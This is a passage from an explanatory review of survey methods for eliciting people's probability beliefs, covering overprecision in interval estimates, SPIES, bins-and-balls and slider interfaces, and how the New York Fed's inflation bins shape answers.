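Winman, Hansson and Juslin turned this into a method in 2004. The researcher picks a confidence level, say 80%, and a computer proposes a range around the respondent's own guess, another person's guess or a random number. The respondent says how likely the range is to contain the truth. If Maria gives "1% to 4%" a 90% chance, the computer proposes a narrower range; if she gives it 60%, it proposes a wider one. The computer keeps adjusting the range until her answer matches the chosen level.

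The final ranges showed less overprecision than ranges people produced directly, though some remained. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) report in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* that people who went back to producing ranges afterwards made them as narrow as before. Judging a range one has just produced seems to help less, and Welsh and Begg cite an experiment in which doing so had only a small benefit.

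Asking for each end separately might also make a range easier to produce. Soll and Klayman tried this with 80% ranges in 2004, and overprecision fell modestly. Haran and colleagues found no gain. In their first experiment, 90% ranges contained the truth 74% of the time, whether people gave both ends at once or answered a separate question for each.

### More-Or-Less Elicitation

In Welsh and Begg's method, the respondent compares numbers instead of naming them. The method starts from a range wide enough to include any reasonable answer, such as 0 to 400 circles. The computer draws two values at random, say 100 and 200, and the respondent chooses the one that seems closer to the truth and rates her confidence from 50% (guessing) to 100% (certain). If she is certain that 100 is closer, her answer rules out everything above the midpoint, 150, and the computer discards those values. If she is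 less than certain, the range stays the same. Her final range is what remains after ten such pairs.

The computer calculates a best guess from the less certain choices. If a respondent picks 200 over 100 with 70% confidence, it puts the best guess 70% of the way from 100 to 200, at 170, and then averages the guesses from all the usable pairs. This rule is a convention, since a respondent could be 70% sure that the number is closer to 200 than to 100 and still think it is probably about 400.

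In the circle experiment, about 85% of the ranges from this method contained the true number, against fewer than 30% for three kinds of direct question. But the ranges were also much wider, averaging 264 circles on a scale of 400, compared with 72 to 84 for the direct questions. A student who was never certain of anything would have kept the full scale and been right every time. The best guesses are more persuasive evidence for the method, because they had a correlation of 0.64 with the true numbers, while guesses from the direct questions had a correlation of about zero.

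Students look at the display for longer when they answer ten questions about it, so Welsh and Begg ran a second experiment in which 36 people estimated the same display ten times. The researchers joined each person's ten ranges into one, from the lowest minimum to the highest maximum. The joined ranges contained the truth 69% of the time when the ten estimates came one after another and 89% when 30 other displays were mixed in, compared with 91% for More-Or-Less Elicitation. Much of the benefit may therefore come simply from collecting several fresh judgements from one person, although the mixed version took 17 minutes and the comparisons took three.

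In a third experiment, with 60 participants and 15 general-knowledge questions, 72% of the ranges contained the answer, compared with 37% and 39% for two direct methods. However, the starting range gave participants some help, because for ten of the questions it ran from zero to either two or five times the true answer. This kept them from being wrong by a factor of a hundred, as people often are when they estimate the area of Queensland.

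When people forecast something like inflation, researchers have no true answer from which to set the starting range. Welsh and Begg (2015), in *Reducing overconfidence in forecasting with repeated judgement elicitation*, faced this problem when they asked 158 oil-industry staff to forecast prices, share values and the weather 7 and 28 days ahead. The ranges fell short of full coverage by about 7 points with the comparisons and by more than 25 points when staff typed a minimum and a maximum. But the starting range for the silver price in the American sample was too narrow for the market's swings, so some participants could not have included the true price whatever they chose, and the researchers dropped that question. In a survey of the public, a bad starting range would cause the same problem, and no one would notice until the outcome was known.

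### Rating every interval

Haran and colleagues proposed a method called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), in which people divide 100 percent among a set of bins. Having to consider every bin is meant to make them notice outcomes they would otherwise have missed.

The researcher then calculates a 90% range by starting with the most likely interval and adding neighbouring intervals, the more likely side first, until the total reaches 90%. If the last interval would take the total past 90%, the researcher counts only part of it. In Maria's table, 2% has 30 chances. Adding 3%, 4%, and then both 1% and 5% brings the total to 90, so her 90% range runs from 1% to 5%.

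In the first experiment, 103 people from Pittsburgh forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead in three formats. The SPIES ranges contained the actual temperature 88% of the time, close to the ideal 90%. The figure was 74% both for stated 90% ranges and for ranges from separate questions about each end. The SPIES ranges averaged 32°F wide and the stated ranges 24°F. In the second experiment, 116 people forecast the temperature in Washington, some with SPIES and some with a stated 90% range. The SPIES ranges contained the actual temperature 74% of the time, and the stated ranges 29%. The advantage held with wide and narrow scales and with 10 and 20 intervals.

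These shares are uncertain because the correct answers within each experiment were nearly the same. All the Pittsburgh temperatures fell between 67 and 73°F, so the 88% is the share of people whose range included a temperature of about 70. A cold spell could have made it much lower. The comparison between formats is better supported than the claim that SPIES removes overprecision, especially as SPIES fell 16 points short in Washington.

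A third experiment tested whether using SPIES changes how people think. Participants estimated when 16 American presidents were first elected, using SPIES for eight and 90% ranges for the other eight. Those who used SPIES first gave wider ranges than those who gave ranges first, and Haran and colleagues concluded that the habit of considering more possibilities had carried over. But the SPIES-first group gave ranges for the last eight presidents and the other group for the first eight, and people may become less sure of themselves as a quiz goes on.

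### Does building a distribution make people less sure?

Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2022), set out to confirm the SPIES result with a cleaner test. In the earlier comparisons, one group stated a range and the researchers calculated a range for the other, so the groups differed both in how they thought about the question and in how their confidence was measured. Hu and Simmons suspected that people who see a row of intervals feel they should assign some probability to most of them.

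Showing a respondent extra intervals could widen her range without changing her beliefs. Suppose she is sure that inflation will be between 1% and 4%, and her chances for those four values are 10, 40, 35 and 15. The SPIES calculation gives her a 90% range of 2% to 4%. If she sees seven intervals and politely moves five chances to each of 5%, 6% and 7%, taking them from the three most likely values, her range becomes 1% to 5%.

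To get round this, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants gave a best guess, for example how many points a football team would score. The researchers then randomly assigned some to build a distribution over intervals and others to state a 90% range or do nothing further. Finally, everyone rated their confidence in the best guess and gave the chance that it was within, say, five points of the truth. In one study they could also bet a 20-cent bonus on it. If building a distribution makes people less sure, these answers should be lower among those who built one.

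In ten preregistered studies with more than 11,000 participants, they usually rose. The table gives the average stated chance of being close in five of the studies and how often the guesses were close.

| Study | Prediction | Best guess only | After building a distribution | Guesses that were close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Points in American football | 58.7% | 63.0% | 36–39% |
| 3 | Share of people with a preference | 47.1% | 51.3% | 23% |
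| 4 | Share of people with a preference | 51.1% | 51.2% | 17% |
| 9 | Points in basketball | 56.6% | 62.0% | 33–35% |
| 10 | Points in basketball | 55.8% | 61.0% | 42% |

Participants were already far too confident, so any rise in confidence made them more overconfident. Their confidence rose whether they gave the distribution before or after their best guess, and whether or not the true answer was obvious, except in Study 4, which found no effect in either direction.

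Later studies traced the rise in confidence to assigning percentages. Participants who only ticked the intervals they thought possible were about as confident as those who did nothing. Those who ticked intervals and then gave them percentages became more confident, as did those who only gave percentages. Most people put more than half of the probability on the three intervals around their best guess, and those who put more there were generally more confident. Apparently they see a distribution concentrated around their own guess and take it as support for that guess. The ticking also let Hu and Simmons check their suspicion about politeness. In both basketball studies, more than 60% of the people who did both tasks gave some probability to intervals they had just left unticked.

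The effect is small. In Study 3 it was about a third of a standard deviation on the confidence scale for the first question and less than a tenth by the fourth, so surveys that ask for only one distribution get the effect at its largest. It also varies between people. In two exploratory studies in Hu and Simmons's supplement, the same participants rated their confidence before and after building a distribution. More than 60% did not change their rating, and the rest raised it about as often as they lowered it. Some said the task had reminded them of outcomes they had ignored, which is what Haran and colleagues had hoped it would do.

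One part of the SPIES result still holds, which is that ranges calculated from intervals were wider than stated 90% ranges in most of the studies that compared them. For the preferences in Study 3, the calculated ranges averaged about 41 percentage points and the stated ranges about 37. For the winning margin in football games, the averages were about 39 and 19 points. In two other football studies, the calculated ranges were no wider than the stated ones, or were narrower. Hu and Simmons suggest that the fixed ends of the scale limited the calculated ranges, while people who stated a range had no such limit.

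Hu and Simmons did not find this carryover. They had 1,915 people guess how many others shared a preference, and half of them built a distribution before stating a 90% range for the same question. Both halves gave ranges about 29 points wide, although the distributions people had just built implied ranges of 40 points. Asking for the two ends in one question or two also made no difference. The extra width seems to come from the intervals on the screen, and it disappears when people go back to typing two numbers.

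It remains unclear which width is closer to what people believe. In Study 2, people who gave a higher confidence rating were more willing to bet on their guess, but neither kind of range usefully predicted betting. A researcher who needs ranges that contain the truth more often has some reason to prefer intervals. One who wants to know how unsure respondents feel should probably also ask them that, before they fill in the intervals.

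### Why whole distributions are too narrow as well

Covering the full scale does not eliminate overprecision, and Soll and colleagues studied what remains. They asked about outcomes that vary, such as the commuting time of one randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia. Respondents can be unsure of that number because commuters differ and because they may not know how commuting times vary in Philadelphia. Someone with perfect knowledge would report the actual distribution, and everyone else should report a wider one.

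For example, suppose a respondent thinks the most common category of commuting time holds 60% of workers, but is only 70% sure which category that is. If she is wrong, the category she picked might hold 20%. Her probability that a randomly chosen worker falls in it should then be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48%. Being unsure which category is most common lowers her probability by 12 percentage points from 60%, and this kind of uncertainty can never raise it.

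Soll and colleagues measured how concentrated a distribution is by ranking its N intervals from most to least likely and plotting the running total of probability. If A is the area under that curve, with both axes running from 0 to 1, then

concentration = N/(N − 1) × (2A − 1)

This figure is 0 when every interval has the same probability and 1 when a single interval has all of it. They calculated it for the respondent's distribution, for the true one, and for the true frequencies arranged in the respondent's order of likelihood. The last is the most concentration that the respondent's ranking of the intervals justified.

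In the first experiment, 594 online participants judged commuting times, education, house prices, incomes and temperatures in American cities. Their distributions had an average concentration of 0.44, compared with 0.40 for the true distributions, so people had a fair idea of how much these quantities vary. But given their mistakes about which intervals were most likely, their concentration should have been only 0.24. Half of the gap between 0.44 and 0.24 is the average overconfidence in probability, about 10 percentage points. Telling some participants the true median made them more accurate, but their distributions were no narrower than those of people who had to guess it. In a second experiment, with 672 people, the researchers supplied the most common category and then withdrew it halfway through, which also had no visible effect on width.

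The mistake is clearest in the third experiment. Some participants estimated the share of people in the most common category, whichever it was. They said 42% on average, and the true figure was 41%. Others chose the category they thought most common and estimated the chance that a random person was in it. They said 41%, but the categories they chose held only 28% of people. Their estimate was nearly the same as the first group's, although it should have been lower to allow for the chance that they had picked the wrong category.

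People took some account of their doubts. Among those asked how sure they were of their chosen category, the least confident gave chances 14 points below the other group's estimates, as they should. The most confident gave chances 15 points above those estimates, though even certainty about the category would justify only matching them. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average their ignorance and the variation in the world instead of adding them. About 40% of applicants for this experiment failed a maths quiz and could not take part, so the public would probably do no better.

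### Widening the range afterwards

An easier remedy is to widen the ranges after people give them. Alpert and Raiffa's subjects gave 50% ranges that held about a third of the true values. On a normal curve, the middle third lies within 0.43 standard deviations of the centre and the middle half within 0.67, so a range that holds a third of the values needs to be about 1.56 times as wide to hold half. A respondent or researcher could multiply the width of any reasonable range by 1.5 and treat the result as a 50% range, then multiply that width by 3 for a 95% range.

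With numbers that can't be negative, the stretching works better on ratios. If someone guesses that a building is between 100 and 400 metres tall, the middle value is 200, the square root of 100 × 400, and each end is a factor of 2 away from it. To stretch the range by 1.5, raise that factor to the power of 1.5, which gives 2.83, so the 50% range becomes 71 to 566 metres.

One objection to multiplying stated ranges by a fixed factor is that the narrowness is a psychological problem, which a formula will not correct consistently. Alpert and Raiffa found large differences between questions and between people, and respondents who know their ranges will be multiplied may widen them in advance. The factor needed also differed between the two temperature experiments by Haran and colleagues. Assuming normal distributions, the stated 90% ranges in Pittsburgh needed to be about 1.5 times as wide to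 contain the truth 90% of the time. In Washington, where only 24 people gave such ranges, they needed to be 4.4 times as wide.

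## Asking people to fill bins

A bins-and-balls task asks the respondent for probabilities across the whole scale, whereas a range leaves the researcher to guess how she distributes probability inside and outside it. The screen shows a row of bins, each labelled with an interval of possible values, and she divides a set of balls among them. There are often 100 balls, so that each one stands for one chance in 100.

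Suppose the commuter gets this task instead of a range question about tomorrow's journey. She sees ten bins, from "10 to 15 minutes" up to "55 minutes or more", with a plus and a minus button under each and a counter that reads "100 balls left". She clicks the plus button under "20 to 25". A ball drops into the bin and the counter falls to 99. She keeps clicking until that column looks right, fills the bins beside it, and adds a few balls further out for days when a signal fails. With the counter at zero, she decides that the column for 25 to 30 minutes is too tall and takes four balls out of it, so the counter goes back up to 4. The submit button works only when the counter reads zero, so she has to find a place for those four before she can go on. She ends up with this histogram:

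| Minutes | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–30 | 30–35 | 35–40 | 40–45 | 45–50 | 50–55 | 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | 2 | 28 | 34 | 16 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Running total | 2 | 30 | 64 | 80 | 89 | 94 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The researcher can now calculate the usual summaries without choosing a curve.

- **Mean.** Treat every ball as a journey at the midpoint of its bin and take the average: (2 × 12.5 + 28 × 17.5 + … + 1 × 52.5)/100 = 24.75 minutes.
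- **Median.** The 50th ball is in the bin from 20 to 25 minutes. The bins below it hold 30 balls, so it is the 20th of the 34 in that bin, which puts the median at 20 + 5 × 20/34 = 22.9 minutes.
- **80% range.** Leave out ten balls at each end. The 10th ball is the 8th of 28 in its bin, at 15 + 5 × 8/28 = 16.4 minutes. The 90th is the first of 5 in its bin, at 35 + 5 × 1/5 = 36 minutes.
- **Tail probability.** The bins from 30 minutes upwards hold 9 + 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 20 balls, so she gives a 20% chance to a journey of more than half an hour.

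When she answered with a range, that last figure was anywhere from 8% to 37%, depending on how the researcher interpreted "between 15 and 35". With the histogram, the researcher still has to make one small assumption when a question falls inside a bin. If her train leaves in 33 minutes, the researcher has to decide how to spread the nine balls within the 30-to-35 bin, and spreading them evenly gives a 14.6% chance of missing it. The commuter can also show the rail strike, which a range hides, by putting one pile of balls at 15 minutes and another at 35.

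### What the balls and the picture do

Respondents who place balls in bins express each probability as a count. Sharpe, Goldstein and Blythe (2000), in *The Distribution Builder*, expected this to suit people, who understand frequencies better than probabilities. Respondents also don't have to learn the word "median", and they can see when one column is twice as tall as another. Goldstein, Johnson and Sharpe (2008), in *Choosing Outcomes versus Choosing Products*, cite earlier work in which histograms helped people estimate how much investments vary. However, that work concerned reading histograms, which is a different task from building them.

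The bin format also rules out some errors. In answers to fixed-interval questions, the running total sometimes falls where it should rise. This can't happen with balls, because no bin can hold fewer than zero. Quantiles calculated from the bins are therefore always in the right order, and the total is always 100.

The counter can't prevent a bored respondent from dropping all 100 balls into one bin, or a confused one from reading the scale backwards. The number of balls also limits how finely people can answer. With 20 balls, each is worth 5%, so someone who sees a 1% chance of a very long delay has to report either 0% or 5%. Maria's chances for inflation were all multiples of 5, so 20 balls would have been enough for her.

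### Figures, beans, sliders and a single stroke

*Build your own distribution builders*, from Decision Science News, traces the method as far back as 1976, when it was done with poker chips. Sharpe and his co-authors made an on-screen version in 2000. The user moved 64 small figures from a row at the bottom up a scale of retirement income, expressed as a percentage of income in the last year of work. One figure represented the user, who didn't know which. After the user submitted the arrangement, the figures disappeared one by one until only the user's was left, which let the user feel what a 1-in-64 chance is like.

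Sharpe and colleagues wanted to learn what investors prefer, not what they expect. With no limit, a user would have put every figure in the top row, so each arrangement had a cost based on market prices, and the one she submitted had to use up her budget. The risk-free choice was to put all 64 figures in the 65% row. If she moved 4 of them down to the 35% row, she could afford to move 12 up to 200%. The 2008 version used 100 markers and let people drag a whole row at once. A researcher who wants to measure beliefs can leave out the budget. Quentin André has since written a free version that anyone can add to an online experiment.

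Surveys of the public needed a quicker method. Delavande and Rohwedder (2008), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities in Internet Surveys*, gave respondents 20 balls and seven bins and asked about their future Social Security benefits, the American state pension. Where computers are impractical, interviewers can use beans and a sheet of paper with intervals drawn on it. In *Eliciting Probabilistic Expectations with Visual Aids in Developing Countries*, Delavande, Giné and McKenzie (2012) tested versions of this method in India, varying the number of beans, the order of the questions, and whether the intervals were fixed in advance or built around the respondent's own answers. More beans and more intervals added precision, but the results otherwise barely changed, which is encouraging for anyone who has to adapt the task to local conditions.

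Other versions don't use balls. *Eliciting a Distribution* gives an example in which respondents type the probability that a randomly selected person's quiz score falls in each of several ranges, and the entries should sum to 100. Typing is quick for people who already have numbers in mind, but they have to keep track of the sum in their heads, and they don't see a picture of their distribution unless the page draws one. A researcher can also provide one slider per bin, a common way of running the SPIES method described above. Crosetto and De Haan (2022), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, tested a click-and-drag interface against both typed entries and sliders.

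DiBerardino, Filipowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Plinko*, let people draw the whole histogram at once. Students watched a ball fall through a triangle of pegs into one of 40 slots, and drew bars under the slots with a mouse or a finger to show where they expected later balls to land. The bars could have any total height, because only their relative heights counted. Bars of 20, 60 and 20 millimetres and bars of 10, 30 and 10 both give (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) when each bar is divided by the sum. Drawing is fast enough for people to revise their answer after every ball, and in one experiment they could do so 400 times.

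The drawings also contained shapes that a range question would have missed. Before seeing any balls, 86 of 263 students drew a histogram with two peaks, according to one researcher's classification by eye. Drawing with a stroke has its own bias, however. After 50 balls, the drawings looked more like a smooth bell curve than the bumpy record of where the balls had landed. DiBerardino and colleagues think the students were simplifying what they had seen, but concede that a smooth curve is also easier to draw.

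### Usable answers and repeatable answers

Delavande and Rohwedder randomly gave half their respondents the 20 balls and half an older method, a series of percent-chance questions like those of Dominitz and Manski. They concluded that the main advantage of the balls was that virtually everyone gave a usable answer. They lost 20% of the percent-chance answers because the stated chances fell where they should have risen, as they report in a later paper, *Individuals' Uncertainty about Future Social Security Benefits and Portfolio Choice* (2010). All the respondents were Americans who regularly used the internet, and most were over 50.

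This is partly by design, since the ball format can't record an answer that breaks the rules. Someone who would have given muddled percentages may have placed her balls just as carelessly. Still, the percent-chance half lost a fifth of its answers, and the people who gave those answers may well have differed from the rest.

The ball answers were also more tightly concentrated around people's best guesses. Further experiments by Delavande and Rohwedder ruled out a tendency to choose the middle bins as the explanation. Nobody knows the true distribution of a person's future pension, so the comparison can't show which format came closer to what people believed. The spread of the answers contained some information, because respondents who were less sure of their benefits held a smaller share of their wealth in stocks, as economic theory predicts. But cautious people may be both less sure of their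 pensions and less keen on stocks, which could also explain this pattern.

Another way to judge a format is to ask the same people twice. Goldstein and colleagues had people build two retirement distributions in one session, starting from an empty screen each time, and calculated each person's risk aversion from each distribution. The two estimates correlated at 0.70 in the first year and 0.80 in a second session a year later. Between the two sessions, the correlation was 0.43, or 0.58 after correcting for noise within each session. These correlations are for a preference, which can change in a year, and each histogram was reduced to a single number, so they provide fairly little evidence about whether someone would place 100 balls for next year's inflation the same way twice.

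The Plinko researchers compared whole histograms that the same people drew twice. Thirty students drew their expectations, and then a staged computer failure interrupted them. They read nonsense words on another machine for about two minutes, then drew their expectations again. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same shape), a student's two drawings had an average similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.33 for drawings paired at random.

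So the drawings partly reflected the individual student, but a score of 0.50 is not high for drawings made two minutes apart. This is partly because of the measure, which gives a similarity of zero if a student draws one spike over slot 18 and later one over slot 19, although the two answers mean almost the same. Nearly all the low scores came from pairs in which at least one drawing was jagged, with a few scattered bars. Students who drew smooth shapes mostly repeated them.

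### Distribution Builder against sliders

*Different methods elicit different belief distributions* (Hu and Simmons, 2024) compared a bins-and-balls task, called Distribution Builder, with a format that had a slider for each bin. Across ten preregistered studies with 14,553 participants, the balls gave more accurate distributions, except when the true distribution was right-skewed, with most values low and a long tail of high ones. The results were mixed in that case.

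Most of the studies were known-distribution tests. An earlier poster by the same pair, *What Is The Best Way to Elicit Belief Distributions?*, lists some of the material, including the fuel economy of 50 cars, Covid testing rates in 20 American states, and 50 adults' heart rates. Hu and Simmons measured error as the difference between the number of values a participant reported in a bin and the number shown, averaged over the bins. The table gives this error for four of the studies. The last column shows the error someone would make by ignoring the numbers and giving every bin the same share.

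| Study | True shape | Distribution Builder | Sliders | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right-skewed | 3.43 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| 1 | Left-skewed | 3.43 | 3.66 | 4.16 |
| 1 | Symmetric | 2.85 | 3.16 | 4.73 |
| 2 | Right-skewed | 2.51 | 2.45 | 2.78 |
| 2 | Left-skewed | 2.68 | 2.97 | 2.78 |
| 5 | Right-skewed | 1.59 | 1.73 | 1.60 |
| 5 | Symmetric | 1.68 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 6 (real quantities) | Right-skewed | 2.42 | 2.61 | 2.78 |
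| 6 (real quantities) | Left-skewed | 2.55 | 2.86 | 2.78 |

The gap between the formats is small. In Study 6, participants sorted 50 values into eight bins, with an average error of 2.5 per bin, or 20 in total. Each misplaced ball adds one error to each of two bins, so about 10 of the 50 balls were in the wrong bin, compared with about 11 with sliders. Reliably detecting a difference of one ball takes samples of this size.

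Both formats look poor compared with giving every bin an equal share (last column). In Study 6, slider users were about as accurate as equal shares, and ball users were only about 10% better. In Study 5, where the symmetric distribution was nearly flat, both groups had more than twice the error of equal shares. This error measure ignores the distance between bins. Hu and Simmons also used the largest gap between the reported and true running totals, which penalizes near misses less, and reached much the same conclusions.

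In Studies 2 and 3, the same people used both formats, in random order. Those who began with sliders did clearly worse with them than with the balls. For those who began with the balls, the sliders were as good or slightly better. Hu and Simmons attribute this to practice, since people improved on their second attempt. Surveys usually ask only once, so first attempts are more relevant. On first attempts, the average error in Study 2 was roughly 2.8 for both formats. In Study 3 it was roughly 2.8 for sliders and 2.6 for balls.

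Study 7 used general-knowledge questions about weight, age, temperature and walking time. Ball users put about 1 percentage point more probability on the bin with the right answer when the answer was towards the low end of the scale, and 2.5 points more when it was in the middle.

Hu and Simmons also checked whether the histograms matched people's own beliefs. In a follow-up study, 2,891 participants predicted what share of the others would choose one of two options, and built a distribution for that share. They then said which option most people would choose and how confident they were. Someone who was 80% sure that most people would choose the first option should have put about 80% of her probability on shares above 50%. The average mismatch was 19.5 percentage points with the balls and 22.2 with sliders.

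In 20% of the answers with balls and 27% with sliders, the histogram did not give the larger share of probability to the option that the person then predicted would win. The counter guarantees that the balls add up, but not that the histogram agrees with the person's prediction.

### Starting at the left

Hu and Simmons recorded which bin people filled first. Slider users were more likely than ball users to begin with the first bin on the screen, usually the lowest, and they put too much probability in the low bins. In a supplementary study using heart rates, 57% of slider users and 42% of ball users began with the first bin. In the follow-up on predictions, the lowest bin received 5.6% of the probability with sliders and 3.1% with balls. This would explain the exception for right-skewed distributions, where most of the true values are low, so overfilling the low bins does little harm and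 can even help.

The best evidence for this comes from Study 10, in which some participants saw the sliders in reverse order, with the highest bin first. The error changed with the order, which would not have happened if people simply favoured low values. Reversed sliders did worse than the balls when the distribution was right-skewed, and about as well when it was left-skewed. Reversing the sliders also raised the average reported mean by 1 to 1.3 points, on distributions with a standard deviation of 7.5.

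Hu and Simmons tried to fix the problem by telling some participants to choose the fullest bin and start there. Most did so, but the instruction increased errors by about a quarter with the balls and a fifth with sliders. These participants picked the right bin but gave it 34% of the probability on average, when it had held 22% of the values. Participants without the instruction gave their fullest bin 26%. Turning the sliders upright did not help either.

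Placing balls one at a time also takes more effort, so ball users might simply think harder. To test this, Hu and Simmons offered 976 people up to $1 for accuracy and let them revise their histograms. Both groups improved by the same small amount, so the gap between them remained.

### When two papers both say "bins"

The interface affects where people place their probability more than how widely they spread it. In Studies 1, 4 and 5, the standard deviations from balls and sliders were nearly the same. The largest differences were in Study 7, where some slider distributions were about 10% wider. Question format mattered much more in the Trump survey by Leemann and colleagues, where one format's standard deviation was more than three times another's.

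A shift in position can still mislead someone who compares two surveys. Suppose sliders lead Maria to put 5 extra chances in the lowest bin, at 1% inflation, and to take one from each of the bins from 3% to 7%. Her mean falls from 3.2% to 3.0%, and her chance of inflation of 5% or more falls from 20% to 17%. If one survey used balls and the next year's used sliders, an economist could mistake this for a drop in expected inflation. Comparing groups within one survey is less of a problem, because everyone uses the same interface and a shared bias mostly cancels out. It cancels less well if one group is more inclined to start at the left and work across.

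Anyone comparing results across papers needs to know what respondents moved, how many units they had, whether the page forced the total to 100, and which bin came first. It also helps to know how many people the researchers excluded. In Hu and Simmons's studies, the share of people who failed the comprehension check twice ranged from under 1% to 11%.

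## How the choice of bins changes the answer

Switching from balls to sliders changed answers by the equivalent of about one ball in fifty, but relabelling the bins can move the average forecast by several percentage points. This matters to central banks, which use bin questions to track households' inflation expectations. American inflation rose from 1.2% in late 2020 to 7.2% a year later, then fell to 2.6% by October 2024, while the best-known set of bins stayed the same.

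### The New York Fed's ten bins

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations asks about 1,200 people a month for the percent chance that inflation over the next twelve months will fall in each of ten bins. Five bins cover inflation: 0 to 2%, 2 to 4%, 4 to 8%, 8 to 12%, and 12% or more. The other five have the same limits but cover deflation (falling prices). Zero is in the middle of the scale, the four bins nearest to it are half as wide as their neighbours, and the two end bins are open. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and several others have adopted the format. The New York Fed bases its published figures on this question, while other household surveys rely on a point forecast, a single number from each person, according to *whats happening with inflation expectations* (2025).

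A researcher can calculate a mean from the middles of the bins, as with the commuter's balls. Maria would run into trouble before that, because she thinks in whole percentages and the survey doesn't say whether exactly 2% belongs to the bin above or the bin below. If she always chooses the bin above, she types 10, 55 and 35 for the three bins from 0 to 8%, and her mean is

0.10 × 1 + 0.55 × 3 + 0.35 × 6 = 3.85%

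If she always chooses the bin below, she types 40, 40 and 20, and her mean is 2.8%, compared with 3.2% in her own table. Krüger and Pavlova (2019) point out the gap in the wording in *Quantifying Subjective Uncertainty in Survey Expectations*, but doubt that it matters much in practice.

Calculating a respondent's mean requires an assumption about the end bins, because "12% or more" has no midpoint. A common rule treats an open bin as twice as wide as its neighbour, so this one would run from 12 to 20% and have a midpoint of 16%. A respondent who is certain that inflation will be 30% is then recorded as expecting 16%.

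The New York Fed calculates its official uncertainty figures with a method that Engelberg, Manski and Williams proposed in 2009. The method fits a flexible beta curve to the running total of the probabilities if a respondent uses three or more bins, and a triangular curve if they use one or two. Krüger and Pavlova object that a single bin gives little reason to prefer a triangle to any other shape, and that the results can jump when a respondent goes from two bins to three. Between 2014 and 2017, about 30% of respondents used one or two bins for next year's inflation, and about 40% put some probability in an open bin. Fewer than 20% of professional forecasters in a similar survey used an open bin for any measure of inflation.

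Krüger and Pavlova suggest a measure of uncertainty that doesn't require fitting a curve. It is the sum over all bins of P × (1 − P), where P is the running total of probability up to and including that bin. Maria's answers of 10, 55 and 35 give 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.32. The measure requires no assumption about the open bins. But it is zero for anyone who puts all their probability in a single bin, whether that bin is two points wide or four.

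### Why bins suggest answers

Someone who has never thought about next year's inflation can still learn something from the question. The researchers presumably chose the numbers for a reason, so values in the middle of the scale look normal and those at the ends look extreme. People also tend to favour the middle of any scale. Bins marked "deflation" can make respondents think of a possibility that many would not otherwise have considered.

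*Measuring Inflation Expectations* (Becker, Duersch and Eife, 2023) tested how much the scale matters by giving each of 1,301 Americans one of 13 versions of it in December 2021. One version was the New York Fed's. The others moved that scale up or down, stretched or shrank it, or split or merged the bins near zero. About 100 people answered each version.

| Change to the scale | Closed bins run from | Average mean forecast | Average standard deviation |
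|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12 to 12% | 5.6% | 3.1 |
| Moved down 12 points | −24 to 0% | −0.3% | 3.8 |
| Moved down 4 points | −16 to 8% | 4.3% | 3.3 |
| Moved up 4 points | −8 to 16% | 6.6% | 3.4 |
| Moved up 12 points | 0 to 24% | 8.2% | 3.5 |
| Shrunk to a quarter | −3 to 3% | 2.6% | 1.1 |
| Shrunk to half | −6 to 6% | 4.6% | 1.8 |
| Doubled | −24 to 24% | 6.2% | 6.1 |
| Quadrupled | −48 to 48% | 11.0% | 8.9 |

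The average forecast of −0.3% exaggerates the effect of moving the scale down 12 points. On that scale, everyone who expected prices to rise had to use the top bin, "0% or more", which the usual rule treats as 0 to 8%, so a person who was sure of 7% inflation counted as expecting 4%. The probability that people gave to deflation is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that rule. It was 9% on the New York Fed's scale, 36% when the scale moved down 12 points and 3% when it moved up 12.

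The standard deviations increase with the width of the bins because people used about six bins on average, however wide the bins were. Someone who expects inflation between 0 and 8% needs three bins on the standard scale but only one on the scale with bins four times as wide. If she uses six on both, she will look far less certain on the wide one.

People also assign more probability to a range of values when it is divided into more bins. When Becker and colleagues split the bins near zero, so that the scale had 14 bins instead of 10, the probability people gave to inflation between −2 and 2% rose from 13% to 20%. When they merged bins to leave six, the probability given to inflation between −8 and 8% fell from 68% to 59%. The New York Fed's narrow bins around zero were meant to let people be more precise there, but they also make households look more confident of low inflation than they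 are.

Unequal bins can even create a second peak. One respondent gave 10% to inflation of 2 to 4%, 15% to 4 to 8%, 45% to 8 to 12% and 30% to anything higher. These probabilities have a single peak, at 8 to 12%. But the height of a histogram bar is the probability per percentage point, which is 5% in the first of these bins, 3.75% in the second and 11.25% in the third. The histogram therefore dips in the second bin, which the respondent probably didn't intend. The same thing happened with 112 of the 1,279 people in the analysis.

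In June 2022, the Bundesbank included three of the versions in its survey and analyzed answers from 4,094 households. Moving the scale up 4 points raised the average inflation forecast from 6.6% to 7.2% and cut the probability of deflation from 7.1% to 3.7%. The mean shifted less than in the American survey, but the samples were large enough to leave little doubt that the shift was real. In the American data, education, financial literacy and knowledge of the central bank's inflation target did little to consistently reduce the effect of the bins.

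After filling in the bins, the American respondents said whether they expected inflation or deflation and gave a point forecast. The scale they had seen made no clear difference to these answers, so it seems to affect what people type into the bins more than what they expect. Becker and colleagues take this as support for the idea that respondents simply favour the middle of the scale. They also think respondents may reasonably treat the scale as information. As evidence, they note that moving the scale down 12 points had a much larger effect than moving it up 12, but the open bin described above could explain some of that difference.

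### Bins against people's own scenarios

Comparing the different scales shows that bins change people's answers, but it doesn't show what people would have said without bins. In November 2020, Boctor, Coibion and colleagues (2024, *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations*) asked the same American households to fill in the ten bins and also to choose their own low, medium and high inflation rates and divide 100 points among them.

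Households gave deflation a probability of up to 33.5% when they used the bins, but 1.3% when they used their own scenarios. The researchers had already dropped people whose point forecast was below −1%, so hardly anyone in the sample expected a marked fall in prices. About 29% put some probability in all ten bins, including the one for deflation of more than 12%, which last happened in the United States in 1921. Some may have felt they ought to use every bin. Others may have confused deflation with inflation, which would explain why the bins implied unusually high uncertainty among people whose point forecast was near zero.

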